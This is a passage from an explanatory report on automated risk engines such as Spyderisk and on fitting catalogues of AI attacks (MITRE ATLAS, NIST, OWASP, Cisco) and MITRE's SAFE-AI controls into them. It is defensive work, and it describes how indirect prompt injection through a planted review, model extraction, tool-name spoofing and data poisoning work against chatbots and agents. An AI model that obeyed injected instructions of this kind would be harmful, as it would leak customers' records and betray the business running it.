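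On the first pass, the engine raises the loss of integrity in the training data to "medium". No other threat changes, because the secondary threats did not yet have a cause when the engine reached them. The second pass raises the training algorithm's loss of reliability, the third the parameters' loss of integrity, the fourth the model's loss of reliability and the fifth the inaccuracy of the predictions. The sixth pass changes nothing, so the calculation stops.

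The table compares this result with two versions in which the retailer validates the model. This control applies to the step from wrong parameters to an unreliable model.

| Consequence (illustrative levels) | No validation | Validation rated "safe" | Validation rated "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data lose integrity | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training algorithm is unreliable | Medium | Medium | Medium |
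| Parameters lose integrity | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model is unreliable | Medium | Negligible | Low |
| Predictions are inaccurate | Medium | Negligible | Low |
| Resulting risk | High | Very low | Medium |

The first three rows never change, because validation doesn't repair the records. It only keeps a bad model out of use.

Adding a second cause shows how OR works. Suppose an intruder might also edit the parameter file directly, with a likelihood of "low". The parameters' rating stays at "medium", since the clerks' mistakes are the likelier cause. If the retailer then cleans up its records until the likelihood of bad data is "very low", the parameters' rating falls only to "low", because an intruder might still edit the file. Spending more on the records would not lower the rating further.

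The last two columns differ only in how effective the analyst believes validation to be, and that one rating changes the risk by two levels. Validation could easily be worse than either column allows. If the clerks who mislabelled the training records also labelled the cases used for the check, the model will reproduce their mistakes and pass. The calculation won't show this, because it treats controls as fixed inputs that bad data can't weaken. Surridge and colleagues advise analysts to draw a control as an asset if it is a single point of failure. The retailer could draw the clerks' labels as one asset that feeds both training and validation, but an expert would still have to write the threat that carries an error from the labels into validation.

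### Testing the calculation on the steel mill

Phillips and colleagues tested the whole method on the German steel mill attack. The original account is a short passage in *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014*, the annual report of Germany's federal office for information security (BSI). BSI did not name the plant or say when the attack happened. Most accounts date the attack to 2014, the year of the report, but Assante dates it to 2013 in *Industriekontrollsysteme ausser Kontrolle*.

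The attackers used targeted emails to get into the office network and moved from there to the production network. According to a translation by Waterfall Security (2014), a vendor of industrial security products, control components then failed more and more often until the plant had an uncontrolled shutdown. The trade magazine Drives & Controls reports that the damage came from preventing a furnace from being shut down normally.

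Phillips and colleagues at Southampton tested their calculation on a cyber attack on a German steel mill. Three industrial security specialists, Lee, Assante and Conway (2014), had reconstructed the incident from the public account in their case study, *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*. Phillips and colleagues drew an office network and a plant network with a router between them, calculated the most likely route to the furnace and compared it with the case study.

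They had to make several assumptions that can't be confirmed from the public account. They gave the plant a modest set of security controls, including passwords, locked doors with chip-and-PIN cards, and securely configured computers. They rated the workstation that ran the furnace software as "medium" for freedom from exploitable flaws. They set the impact to high both for losing control of the furnace and for the furnace becoming unreliable.

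The engine rated both consequences as medium likelihood and high risk, and traced both to a malicious email attachment on an office laptop. From the laptop, the attacker could reach the plant network, exploit a flaw in the workstation, take over the furnace software and send the furnace false instructions. This route matched the published account.

The attacker could also guess the password for the furnace software, but only after reaching the plant network. Guessing the password had a "low" likelihood and reaching the network a "medium" one. The AND rule takes the lower level, so this route was "low". It did not affect the overall result because the route through the workstation was likelier.

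The researchers then added controls in two rounds.

| Controls | Loss of control of the furnace | Loss of reliability of the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | Medium likelihood, high risk | Medium likelihood, high risk |
| Firewall rule that blocks traffic from the office network to the plant network | Low likelihood, medium risk | Low likelihood, medium risk |
| Second rule that protects the router itself, and a router certified as secure | Negligible likelihood, very low risk | Very low likelihood, low risk |

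After the first round, the most likely attack was through the router. An attacker who took it over could remove the new firewall rule. The second round closed that route. The main remaining threat, which involved no attacker, was that the systems administrator might lose the access card and be unable to get into the building. The card was part of a control that the researchers had assumed at the start.

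This sequence is the best evidence in the study. After each fix, the engine found the next weakest route, including one through the fix itself that analysts working by hand could easily miss. The match with the real attack is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the case study is informed guesswork. Lee and colleagues had no information on how the attackers got from the office network to the plant network, so they inferred a likely route from similar incidents. Assante calls the attack path in the German article purely hypothetical. For the middle of the route, the engine's result therefore matches the judgement of experienced specialists, but nobody has shown that the attackers went that way.

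The result also depends on the ratings. If the researchers had rated the workstation one level more trustworthy, the route through it would have dropped to "low" and tied with guessing the password. A single case also can't show whether the levels are right. "Medium" means that an attack should succeed every year or so, and one damaged furnace is consistent with that rate or one a hundred times lower. Checking the levels would take records from many plants over many years. Phillips and colleagues were planning a comparison with CORAS, an established method of drawing and analysing risks by hand. That could show whether the two methods agree, but not whether either is right.

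### Why the researchers gave up probabilities

An earlier version of the engine did use probabilities. *Run-time risk management in adaptive ICT systems*, a 2013 paper by Surridge, Nasser and colleagues, describes software that monitored a running system and worked out which threat best explained what it detected. The software used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to every combination of causes. The researchers tested it on a scenario in which several companies at an airport exchange data.

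The number of combinations doubles with each added cause. An event with three possible causes, each present or absent, needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. If each of the steel mill's 871 threats had just three causes, somebody would have to supply nearly 7,000 numbers. Shortcuts exist, such as assuming that each cause acts independently, but even those need one number for every link.

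Phillips and colleagues say they dropped the Bayesian approach because it needed too many of these probabilities. Surridge and colleagues add that the numbers are hard to obtain and differ from one system to the next, which made the approach unworkable for a reusable knowledge base. An expert can write once, for everyone, that bad training data make a model unreliable, but the probability that they do so depends on the data, the model and its use.

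The change was reasonable for a tool meant for small organisations, and it can be reversed. The equations work equally well with probabilities, or with a simulation based on how often events happen, if the numbers are available.

Surridge and colleagues acknowledge that levels are less useful for reasoning backwards from a failure to its cause, because there are so few levels that many routes to the failure come out equally likely. The 2013 version was built for that kind of diagnosis. For example, an engineer who finds that the retailer's fraud model has started refusing honest customers would want to know whether to suspect the records, the parameter file or a malicious user, but Spyderisk might rate all three as "medium".

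The arithmetic has other drawbacks, which the papers don't discuss. Spyderisk tends to underrate systems with many small weaknesses. Suppose ten unrelated faults could each make the fraud model fail, and each has a one per cent chance of happening this year. The chance of at least one is nearly ten per cent, a full level higher, but the engine keeps the consequence at the level of a single fault. Spyderisk also tends to overrate long, fragile attacks. If an attacker must complete ten independent steps, each with an even chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, but the engine gives it the likelihood level of a single step.

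A similar problem arises with groups. Phillips and colleagues point out that one "Staff" icon in the steel mill model can represent a workforce of any size. Ten thousand employees are far more likely than ten to include someone who opens a malicious attachment, but the modelled likelihood stays the same unless the analyst remembers to lower the rating.

### How well the arithmetic suits learned models

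The logic of causes and effects applies fairly easily to machine learning, as the training-data example shows. The levels are harder to apply because they were designed for events that either happen or don't, such as a break-in or a disk failure.

The number of errors in a dataset is a poor guide to the damage they do. If a hundred random claims out of the retailer's million past claims are mislabelled, the fraud model will probably work as well as before. If all hundred concern the same new product, and the retailer has few other claims for it, the model may learn to refuse every refund on that product. Spyderisk treats both cases as a "loss of integrity" and passes the same level down the chain. An expert could weaken the link from data to training by giving the threat a lower frequency, but the frequency is part of the knowledge base, so the link would be equally weak in both cases and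 for every other user. The analyst can only adjust the starting level, and to do that sensibly would first have to find out how the errors affect the model. That would mean testing the model, after which the retailer would have less need of the calculation.

Failures that appear only on some inputs are also hard to rate, because their frequency depends on how many inputs the system handles. Suppose the fraud model wrongly refuses one claim in a thousand. A retailer that handles 2,000 claims a day will see two wrongful refusals daily, which is "high" on the scale. A small shop using the same model on 20 claims a day will see one about every seven weeks, which falls between "high" (hours to days) and "medium" (every year or so).

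Spyderisk partly avoids this by defining a loss of reliability as errors of "an unacceptable frequency or extent". The likelihood then refers to the model becoming unacceptable rather than to each wrong answer. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and for whom. A model that averages one error in a thousand could still wrongly refuse half the claims for one product. An attacker could also search for inputs that cause errors. A mistake that customers trigger by accident once a year may happen daily after a fraud ring discovers it, so an error rate measured on ordinary claims is a poor basis for the rating.

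The engine's arithmetic is about right for copies of the same model. Suppose the retailer refuses a refund only if two models both flag the claim. A wrongful refusal requires both to be wrong, so the engine applies AND and takes the lower of the two levels. If each model is wrong on one claim in a hundred and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only one claim in ten thousand, and the engine's answer is far too pessimistic. But if the second model is a copy of the first, it will usually make the same mistakes, so both will be wrong on about one claim in a hundred. Taking the lowest level is correct for events that always happen together. For two models from different suppliers trained on much the same data, the chance that both are wrong is somewhere between these two figures, and the engine's levels can't express it.

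The analyst can also draw the shared parameter file once and link every copy to it, so that one fault reaches them all. But the engine doesn't add up the damage. Step 9 gives a threat the highest single risk that it causes, so a faulty file gets the same risk level whether it affects one shop or two hundred. The analyst would have to account for the combined damage by hand, for example by adding the chain's total refunds as an asset with a higher impact level.

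Models that learn from their own results are the hardest case. If the retailer retrains the fraud model each month on claims the model itself has judged, each month's mistakes enter the next month's training data, and the errors may grow. Spyderisk can represent this loop, and its calculation will finish. But its rule only picks the highest or lowest of the existing levels, so it can't produce a level above the ones it started with. If bad data enter the loop at "medium", the predictions will stay at "medium" however many times the retailer retrains the model.

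## Fitting catalogues of AI attacks into the engine

The calculation can only rank threats that experts have written into the knowledge base, and Senior and Taylor added few that are specific to AI. Public catalogues describe many more, but experts can't copy the entries in directly, because publishers write them for people to read and differ in what they count as one entry.

### What one entry describes

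MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers. It lists techniques, such as hiding instructions in a web page for a chatbot to read, and assigns each to at least one tactic, the attacker's purpose at that stage of the attack. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, from September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0, from November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, so these totals are already out of date.

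The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is a classification scheme rather than a numbered list of attacks. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, corrupting the retailer's past refund claims is an attack at the training stage, while sending the chatbot misleading messages is an attack after deployment. Knowledge matters because an attacker who has the model's parameter file can plan far more precisely than one who sees only its answers.

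The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes a Top 10 for applications that use large language models. Each entry describes a broad weakness of the application, with attack scenarios and suggested remedies. The current edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), came out in August. OWASP has also published a separate Top 10 for AI agents since December 2025.

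Cisco's catalogue mixes attacks with harms. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 objectives, defined as attackers' goals, and divides them into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Of the subtechniques, 25 are kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech or unauthorised medical advice. Two further lists cover 22 threats to the AI model supply chain and 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

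Chang and colleagues argue that the older catalogues each cover only part of the problem. That is fair, but when they compared the catalogues on seven dimensions, they gave their own, Cisco's, a "yes" on every one. They also gave ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for AI agents three months earlier.

### From an entry to a threat

An expert adding a threat to an engine like Spyderisk has to specify the asset the threat affects, the system arrangement that makes it possible, its cause and consequence, and the controls that would block it. The catalogues supply these details unevenly.

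| What the engine needs | MITRE ATLAS | NIST taxonomy | OWASP LLM Top 10 | Cisco framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Only in the description | Implied by the type of model and the life-cycle stage | The application as a whole | File types for supply-chain threats, otherwise only in the description |
| Precondition | Only in the description | The attacker's knowledge and capabilities, but not the system's layout | In prose, and sometimes the entry itself | Only in examples |
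| Cause | Always an attacker | Always an attacker | An attacker, an accident or the model's own errors | An attacker, except for some harmful content |
| Consequence | Implied by the tactic | The attacker's goal | In prose, and sometimes the entry itself | Implied by the objective |
| Control | Linked mitigations | Mitigations for classes of attack | Mitigations in each entry | Mostly missing, except for the supply-chain and protocol threats |

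NIST's attacker goals are the closest match to the engine's consequences. Three of them, availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, correspond roughly to the usual losses of availability, integrity and confidentiality. The taxonomy adds a fourth for generative AI, misuse enablement, which means getting a model to help with something its developers forbid. This goal is harder to match to a loss. If a visitor gets the retailer's chatbot to write a phishing email, nobody has seen or changed the retailer's data and the service is still running.

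The precondition takes the most work because an expert has to turn it into a matching pattern. Chang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's real database tool, but with higher priority. Agents that call the tool by name then connect to the attacker's version. The pattern for this attack could include an agent, a tool registry that the agent consults, and a link that lets outsiders add tools to the registry. A prohibited node could represent a service that verifies who supplied each tool. The knowledge base would also need new classes for the agent and the registry.

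Spyderisk's calculation uses ratings for the frequency of a threat and the effectiveness of each control strategy, but none of the catalogues supplies either. ATLAS comes nearest with its maturity field, which records the level of evidence behind a technique. For example, a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. Maturity is useful for deciding which threats to add first, but it is a poor substitute for frequency, since an attack can be easy to demonstrate and still be rare, or common against banks and almost unknown against shops.

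### Three entries, field by field

Indirect prompt injection, model extraction and confident false output illustrate how much of a catalogue entry remains after conversion for the engine. All the catalogues cover the first two, which are attacks, in some form, but only OWASP and Cisco include false output that no attacker caused.

| Field | Indirect prompt injection | Model extraction | Confident false output |
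|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in OWASP's list | LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection | Part of LLM06:2026, Unbounded Consumption | LLM07:2026, Misinformation |
| Entry in Cisco's list | AITech-1.2 | AITech-10.1 | AISubtech-15.1.19 |
| Asset | The chatbot | The model's parameters | The chatbot's answer |
| Precondition | The chatbot reads text that outsiders can write | Outsiders can submit inputs and see the results | A person or program acts on the answer |
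| Cause | A malicious outsider | A malicious outsider | The model's ordinary errors |
| First consequence | The retailer loses control of the chatbot | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of accuracy |
| Later consequences | Leaked or altered records | Fraud that the model fails to detect | Wrong refunds, wasted staff time |
| Controls | Input filters, narrower permissions | Limits on the number of queries | Answers drawn from current sources, checks before anyone acts |

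#### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose a fraudster posts a product review that contains instructions for the retailer's chatbot. A customer later asks about the product, and the chatbot reads the review and follows the instructions. The pattern for this attack is easy to write. It needs a language model, a data source that outsiders can write to, a "reads" link between them, and a link from the model to something valuable, such as the customer records.

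The cause fits less well. The review is exactly what its author wrote, so its integrity and authenticity are intact, and it may be up to date. Spyderisk's nearest attribute for data is "health", which refers to self-spreading malware. The expert would have to broaden that definition or add an attribute for text meant to give the model orders.

The conversion also merges variants. Cisco's taxonomy separates plainly worded injections from disguised ones, but both need the same connections, so a pattern can't distinguish them. This has little effect on the engine, though testers still need the distinction because a filter may stop one kind and miss the other.

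Lasting effects are easier to represent. Security vendor Invicti's account of the new list, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), points out that an injection saved in a model's long-term memory affects every later conversation that uses it. The analyst can represent the memory as data that the chatbot reads and writes, and Spyderisk's repeated passes will propagate the damage.

The entry also helps an expert place and rate controls. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, so mitigations can make injection less likely but can't rule it out. An expert should therefore not give an input filter Spyderisk's top effectiveness rating. Permissions are more dependable because conventional software enforces them, even after an attacker has manipulated the model. Restricting the chatbot's account to one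 customer's records is a control on the later threat, the leak, and can justify a higher rating than the filter. Splitting the attack into small causes and effects lets the expert attach each control to the threat it addresses, whereas an engine with a single "prompt injection" entry would have to attach both controls to that entry.

#### Model extraction

In model extraction, an attacker submits many inputs to a model, records the outputs and uses them to build a copy. A fraud ring might file refund claims through many accounts, note which claims the retailer's fraud model flags, and train a copy on the results. The ring could then test false claims on the copy until it found some that passed.

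Extraction needs a new pattern in Spyderisk because the fraud ring never gets into the retailer's network, so the existing threat of stealing the parameter file doesn't cover it. Each claim is an ordinary use of the service, and only the number of claims and their purpose make them an attack.

The consequence fits "loss of confidentiality" fairly well, but the engine treats this loss as an event that either happens or doesn't, whereas a copy of the model improves gradually. The copy may be useless after a thousand claims and good enough for fraud after fifty thousand, and it may never reproduce the original parameters. The expert has to decide how good a copy must be to count as a loss, and the likelihood then depends on how many claims an attacker can file.

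OWASP's 2026 list groups model cloning with disrupted service and unsustainable costs as results of unbounded consumption, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This grouping helps engineers choose controls, since the same quota on requests can help with all three, but a risk engine has to separate them because they affect different assets. Cisco's entry also needs to be split, because it includes the reconstruction of sensitive data, which harms the customers whose records are in the training data rather than the model's owner.

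#### Confident false output

A customer asks the retailer's chatbot how long she has to return a coat. The policy is 30 days, but the chatbot says 60, as confidently as it gives correct answers. No attacker is involved. Nobody has seen private data, the policy document is unchanged and available, and the chatbot is running normally, so there has been no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the usual sense.

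ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy don't cover misinformation, since both deal with adversaries, but OWASP does. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, OWASP defines it as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person, a workflow or an agent. Possible causes include ambiguous questions, biased data and hallucination, in which a model invents things.

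Senior and Taylor's accuracy attribute is a better match than integrity because it describes whether an output matches reality. With accuracy in the knowledge base, the engine can record the consequence and follow its effects. If an analyst instead stretched "integrity" to mean that information is true, the engine would suggest the usual integrity controls, such as restricting who can edit the policy document, and these would do nothing about the chatbot.

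Invicti describes a case in which a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files a critical ticket, and the engineer on call spends three hours looking for the flaw. An expert could represent this lost time as a loss of availability in the engineer's role. The precondition also fits the engine, because a higher "competence" rating for the engineer makes the later harm less likely. The engineer's competence offers no protection if an agent acts on the false answer directly.

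The difficulty is in starting the chain. In the training-data example, the engine derived inaccurate predictions from faulty records. Here the model sometimes gives false answers even though the records may be sound, the parameters intact and the software free of bugs. The analyst can start the calculation only by lowering the model's reliability by hand. The engine can then work out which assets the errors would affect, but the estimate of how often they occur comes entirely from the analyst.

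### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

Until 2026, OWASP's list was based on practitioners' judgement. Steve Wilson, co-chair of the project, told ReversingLabs that for the new edition the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Classifiers identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The announcement by OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) refers more loosely to "thousands of real-world incidents".

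The result appears below. The last column gives the closest match in an engine, which is a matter of judgement.

| 2026 number | Entry | 2025 number | Closest match in an engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Cause |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Consequence |
| 3 | Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs) | 6 | Precondition |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Cause |
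| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Cause |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (no effective limit on use) | 10 | Precondition |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Consequence |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (users extract instructions or tool descriptions) | 7 | Consequence that makes other attacks easier |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how the application stores and finds text for the model) | 8 | Precondition |
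| 10 | Improper output handling (other software trusts the model's output) | 5 | Precondition |

Rankings by vote and by incidents differed most for misinformation. Invicti reports that practitioners placed it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, and it rose two places. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defence effect", in which teams defend against the attack so heavily that few successful cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the numbers. If an injected instruction makes a chatbot leak customer records, a classifier might reasonably file the case under sensitive information disclosure. False answers probably appear mostly in databases that record harm to people rather than those that record software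 flaws, so the gap between prompt injection and false answers may also depend partly on how many records came from each type of database.

The order also depends on the form in which votes and incidents enter the ranking, which can matter as much as the weights. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, would have scored at least 3.5 (three-quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 11). If sensitive information disclosure came second in both, it would have scored 2 and taken the top place. Prompt injection stayed first, so the votes and incidents must have been combined in some other form, such as shares of the total.

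The project leaders gave the vote more weight because one noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. This weighting is sensible for a reading list, but an engine's builder needs likelihoods, which ranks don't provide. The incident counts don't show how many applications were in use or how many attacks failed. A high rank across the industry also means little for a chatbot with access only to a shop's opening hours. The incidents are still useful for checking the knowledge base. If a common kind of incident matches no threat in the engine, someone should add that threat.

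### Where crosswalks go wrong

A crosswalk links the entries of one catalogue or standard to those of another. If a crosswalk links prompt injection to a control in ISO/IEC 27001, the engine's builder could save time by importing both into the knowledge base. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. Such tables are good for finding relevant material, but several recurring faults make them risky to import directly into an engine.

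One attack often links to many entries. Cisco's taxonomy lists each technique under a single objective, but Chang and colleagues warn that techniques often serve several. They give the example of multi-agent prompt injection, which can also enable data theft, system manipulation and privilege escalation. Detection evasion supports nearly every objective, so linking it to all of them would give an analyst almost no information. If an engine imported each link as a separate threat, one attack would appear several times in the ranked list. This would not distort Spyderisk's likelihoods, because Spyderisk never adds causes together, but an engine that adds up expected losses would count the same attack several times.

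Crosswalks also tend to equate techniques with harms. As the table of OWASP's entries shows, a single Top 10 can mix causes, preconditions and consequences, and one incident can involve all of them. For example, a fraudster injects an instruction into a chatbot that has excessive permissions, and a customer's address leaks. A crosswalk that lists all three entries as equivalents of one ATLAS technique loses the order of events, which the engine needs to calculate whether a control breaks the chain. Cisco's taxonomy builds the same confusion into its numbering. It lists hallucination as a subtechnique under the objective "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content", although objectives are supposed to be attackers' goals. Software that applied this definition literally would treat every false answer as an attack. Chang and colleagues say in their text that harmful content doesn't always come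 from an attack, but the identifier doesn't show this.

Coverage percentages are the most misleading feature because they look like measurements of safety. TheArtOfService's *Cross-Framework Mapping* reports 50 per cent coverage when it compares OWASP's general list of web application risks with the 2025 list for language models, and 62 per cent when the order is reversed. Both comparisons count 11 links and five mapped entries. The percentage changes because the company divides five by ten in the first case and by eight in the second, even though OWASP's list for language models has ten entries. Neither figure shows whether any organisation has put a control in place or whether it works.

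An April 2026 version of OWASP's crosswalk, Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, handled this more carefully. Its web app let users tick the frameworks they follow and see their gaps. The app labelled a score based only on ticks as "unvalidated" and gave a better label to users who uploaded test results. But the highest label, "Tool-Validated", required evidence for at least 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities then in the crosswalk, just under half. The retailer could tick ISO/IEC 27001 and see prompt injection marked as covered while the chatbot's account still had access to every customer record. The same mistake in a risk engine would be to switch on a control because a standard mentions it. The engine would then lower the likelihood of the threat based only on a link in a table.

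Catalogues also change at different speeds, so links that were correct go out of date. Only the first two entries in OWASP's list kept their numbers in 2026. "LLM07" meant system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition and now means misinformation, so an engine that stored the number without the year could recommend secrecy controls for false answers. In April 2026, MITRE ATT&CK also split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (*Updates*, 2026). Software can't determine which of the two should replace an old link to "Defense Evasion", so a person has to reread the entry.

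The same identifier can have different meanings within one document. In Cisco's report, AITech-1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection in the body but goal manipulation in the appendix. OB-002 is data theft in one place and jailbreak, the bypassing of a model's safety rules, in the other. A human reader will notice the mismatch, but an import script will attach whichever controls are linked to the identifier.

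To handle version changes, OWASP's 2026 list replaces the links that used to follow each entry with a single appendix that maps its ten entries to stated versions of nine other frameworks. This stops a link from changing its meaning unnoticed, but ATLAS is on a monthly schedule, so the appendix will soon omit new techniques. An engine's builders can reduce the effect of catalogue changes by writing their own threats and storing each catalogue identifier, with its version, as a label on them. When MITRE or OWASP renumbers its entries, the builders then have to correct the labels, but the patterns and the calculated risks stay the same.

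## Choosing security controls for AI threats

An engine like Spyderisk can suggest a control only if an expert has already linked it to a threat. For attacks on AI, someone has to decide which controls to link, and an assessor then checks that the organisation has them. Large organisations usually do both with a standard catalogue. US federal agencies use NIST's SP 800-53, which gives each control a code. For example, AC-06 is least privilege, the rule that every user and program gets only the access it needs.

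### MITRE's SAFE-AI

In April 2025, MITRE, which also runs ATLAS, published *SAFE-AI*, a method by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) for applying NIST's SP 800-53 control catalogue to AI. *SAFE-AI* lists 40 threats, ties nearly all of them to ATLAS techniques, and names the controls that apply to each. Kressel and colleagues wrote it because NIST had not yet revised the catalogue for AI, and they feared that assessors trained on ordinary systems would miss AI-specific threats.

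They divide a system into four elements:

- The *environment* is the infrastructure, such as networks, computing power and storage.
- The *AI platform* is the application, the AI software and the operating system.
- The *AI model* is the program that turns inputs into predictions, text or other outputs.
- The *AI data* are the data used to train and tune the model.

Every risk has to be dealt with in at least one element, and the same control can mean different things in each. SI-10, for example, covers input checking. For the platform, the assessor asks how the software checks prompts before acting on them. For the model, the assessor also asks how the organisation knows that nobody has tampered with the parameters, and for the data, whether anyone has altered the training set.

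Federal agencies already follow a seven-step process called the NIST Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the AI Risk Management Framework. The steps are Prepare, Categorize, Select, Implement, Assess, Authorize and Monitor, and SAFE-AI changes three of them.

In the Prepare step, the agency finds AI experts to advise on the risks, reconsiders how much AI risk it will tolerate, and checks that the controls shared by all its systems still work for AI. In Select, it looks up the relevant threats, chooses controls for each element, and records them in the system's security plan. In Assess, the assessors add SAFE-AI's interview questions to their usual ones, but their reports keep the same form.

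Many organisations rent their models, which complicates the Select step. If the retailer's chatbot runs on a cloud company's model, the cloud company patches the servers but the retailer decides which records the chatbot can read. Kressel and colleagues call these shared controls "hybrid" and want the security plan to state exactly who is responsible for each part. Otherwise each company may assume the other has dealt with the problem.

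SAFE-AI has no model of the system to search, so it is not an engine, and a person decides which of the 40 threats apply. Its four elements are also much coarser than Spyderisk's asset classes, so chatbots with very different access start with the same list.

### From a threat to its residual risk

Suppose again that a fraudster hides instructions in a product review that the retailer's chatbot will read. SAFE-AI calls this indirect prompt injection and assigns six controls to it, all on the AI platform. One, CM-05, limits who can change the system. The table gives shortened versions of the assessor's questions for the other five, with invented answers from the retailer.

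| Control | Usual meaning | Assessor's question | Retailer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Accounts get only the access they need | What stops the chat plugin from reaching sensitive information? | Its account can read only the logged-in customer's records |
| AU-06, audit record review | Staff review the logs | What audit records exist for the chat plugin? | A log of every database query |
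| SI-03, malicious code protection | Antivirus and similar scanning | What scans for indirect prompt injections? | A filter that checks each review |
| SI-04, system monitoring | Watching for attacks and misuse | How does the system detect indirect prompt injections? | An alert when the chatbot requests unusual records |
| SI-10, information input validation | Checking inputs before using them | What validation prevents indirect prompt injections? | Software that strips hidden text from reviews |

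The questions are the most useful part of SAFE-AI. The retailer could truthfully say that it has SI-03 because it runs antivirus software, but that software wouldn't detect a prompt injection written as ordinary text in a review. Asking about prompt injection by name exposes that gap. Another question, under AC-06, is whether any role has more access than it needs, which would catch the retailer's original mistake of letting the chatbot read every record.

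The expected answers are weaker. Most are sentences with blanks, so for SI-10 the retailer only has to fill in which checks it uses, not how many injected reviews they stop. One answer on data poisoning goes further and requires the organisation to build a set of test cases with answers checked by people, compare the model's results with them, and investigate any differences. A similar answer for prompt injection would have the retailer plant a few hundred malicious reviews and count how many the chatbot obeyed.

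The last part of the row describes the residual risk. Kressel and colleagues warn that the controls offer limited protection, because injected text can come from any source the organisation doesn't control. Nobody can inspect a model's logic as they would ordinary code, so a prompt that looks harmless may still succeed as an attack. The warning is fair, but the manager who has to accept the residual risk also needs to know how large it is. An analyst who puts these controls into Spyderisk would have to choose their effectiveness ratings without help from SAFE-AI.

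An engine's builder should also be careful about importing the threat table directly. The table places all six controls for indirect injection on the platform, so software that read only the table would miss the interview questions about indirect injection in the AI data.

More seriously, the row for direct prompt injection, in which a visitor types the malicious message, omits least privilege, although narrower permissions would limit the damage more than a filter would. The row includes AC-03, access enforcement, but the matching question is about how the organisation approves access to the chat, which is little use to a retailer whose chatbot is open to the public. Least privilege appears under other threats, including "excessive agency", so a full assessment should still reach it, but an analyst who looked up only direct prompt injection would miss it.

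For excessive agency, Kressel and colleagues sensibly recommend limiting an AI component's tools, permissions and autonomy, but they also recommend requiring human approval for all its actions. A retailer that followed this literally would need a clerk to approve every order look-up, and would save little by using an agent. Requiring approval for refunds above a set amount would be more practical, but someone would have to decide the amount and make sure that clerks don't approve everything out of habit.

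### When a model becomes sensitive

Models that learn from confidential records are SAFE-AI's clearest example of a risk that ordinary assessments miss. Suppose the retailer runs a model on its own computers to summarise customer complaints. If the model doesn't change while it reads the complaints, it can't later reveal them to another user. But if the retailer trains the model further on those complaints, some of the information may end up in its parameters, and someone may be able to extract it by asking the right questions. Kressel and colleagues therefore conclude that the retailer must treat the changed model itself as sensitive information.

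They base this on the Bell–LaPadula model, a formal security rule under which information must not flow from a more secure place to a less secure one. Software teams usually move code in the permitted direction, from loosely protected development computers, through testing, to the closely guarded production system. A model trained on production data can't safely move the other way. If a developer copies the retailer's new complaints model to a laptop to fix a fault, the complaints may go with it, even though the developer copied no customer files.

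An engine could apply this rule automatically. In Spyderisk, an expert could write a pattern that finds confidential data linked to a training algorithm and marks the resulting parameters as confidential too. The engine would then report the laptop as a place where customer data could leak, even if the analyst had forgotten that the model was trained on it.

The rule is deliberately cautious. The retailer would have to guard every copy of a model trained on a million complaints, even if the model couldn't reproduce any of them. Tests could show how much a particular model reveals, but a failed attempt to extract a record doesn't prove that a better attempt would also fail. For medical or tax records, the caution is probably worth the extra work.

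The assurance about unchanged models covers only their parameters, but an application may also keep conversation logs or save notes for an agent to read later. The retailer's agent could read a complaint, store the customer's address in its memory and repeat it to someone else a week later, even though the model hasn't changed.

The example also raises doubts about leaving the Categorize step unchanged. In that step, an agency decides how much protection a system needs, based partly on the information it holds. If training can leave tax records stored in a model, the agency should categorise the system again after training. SAFE-AI would be stronger if it added this recommendation to the Categorize step.

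### The Cyber AI Profile

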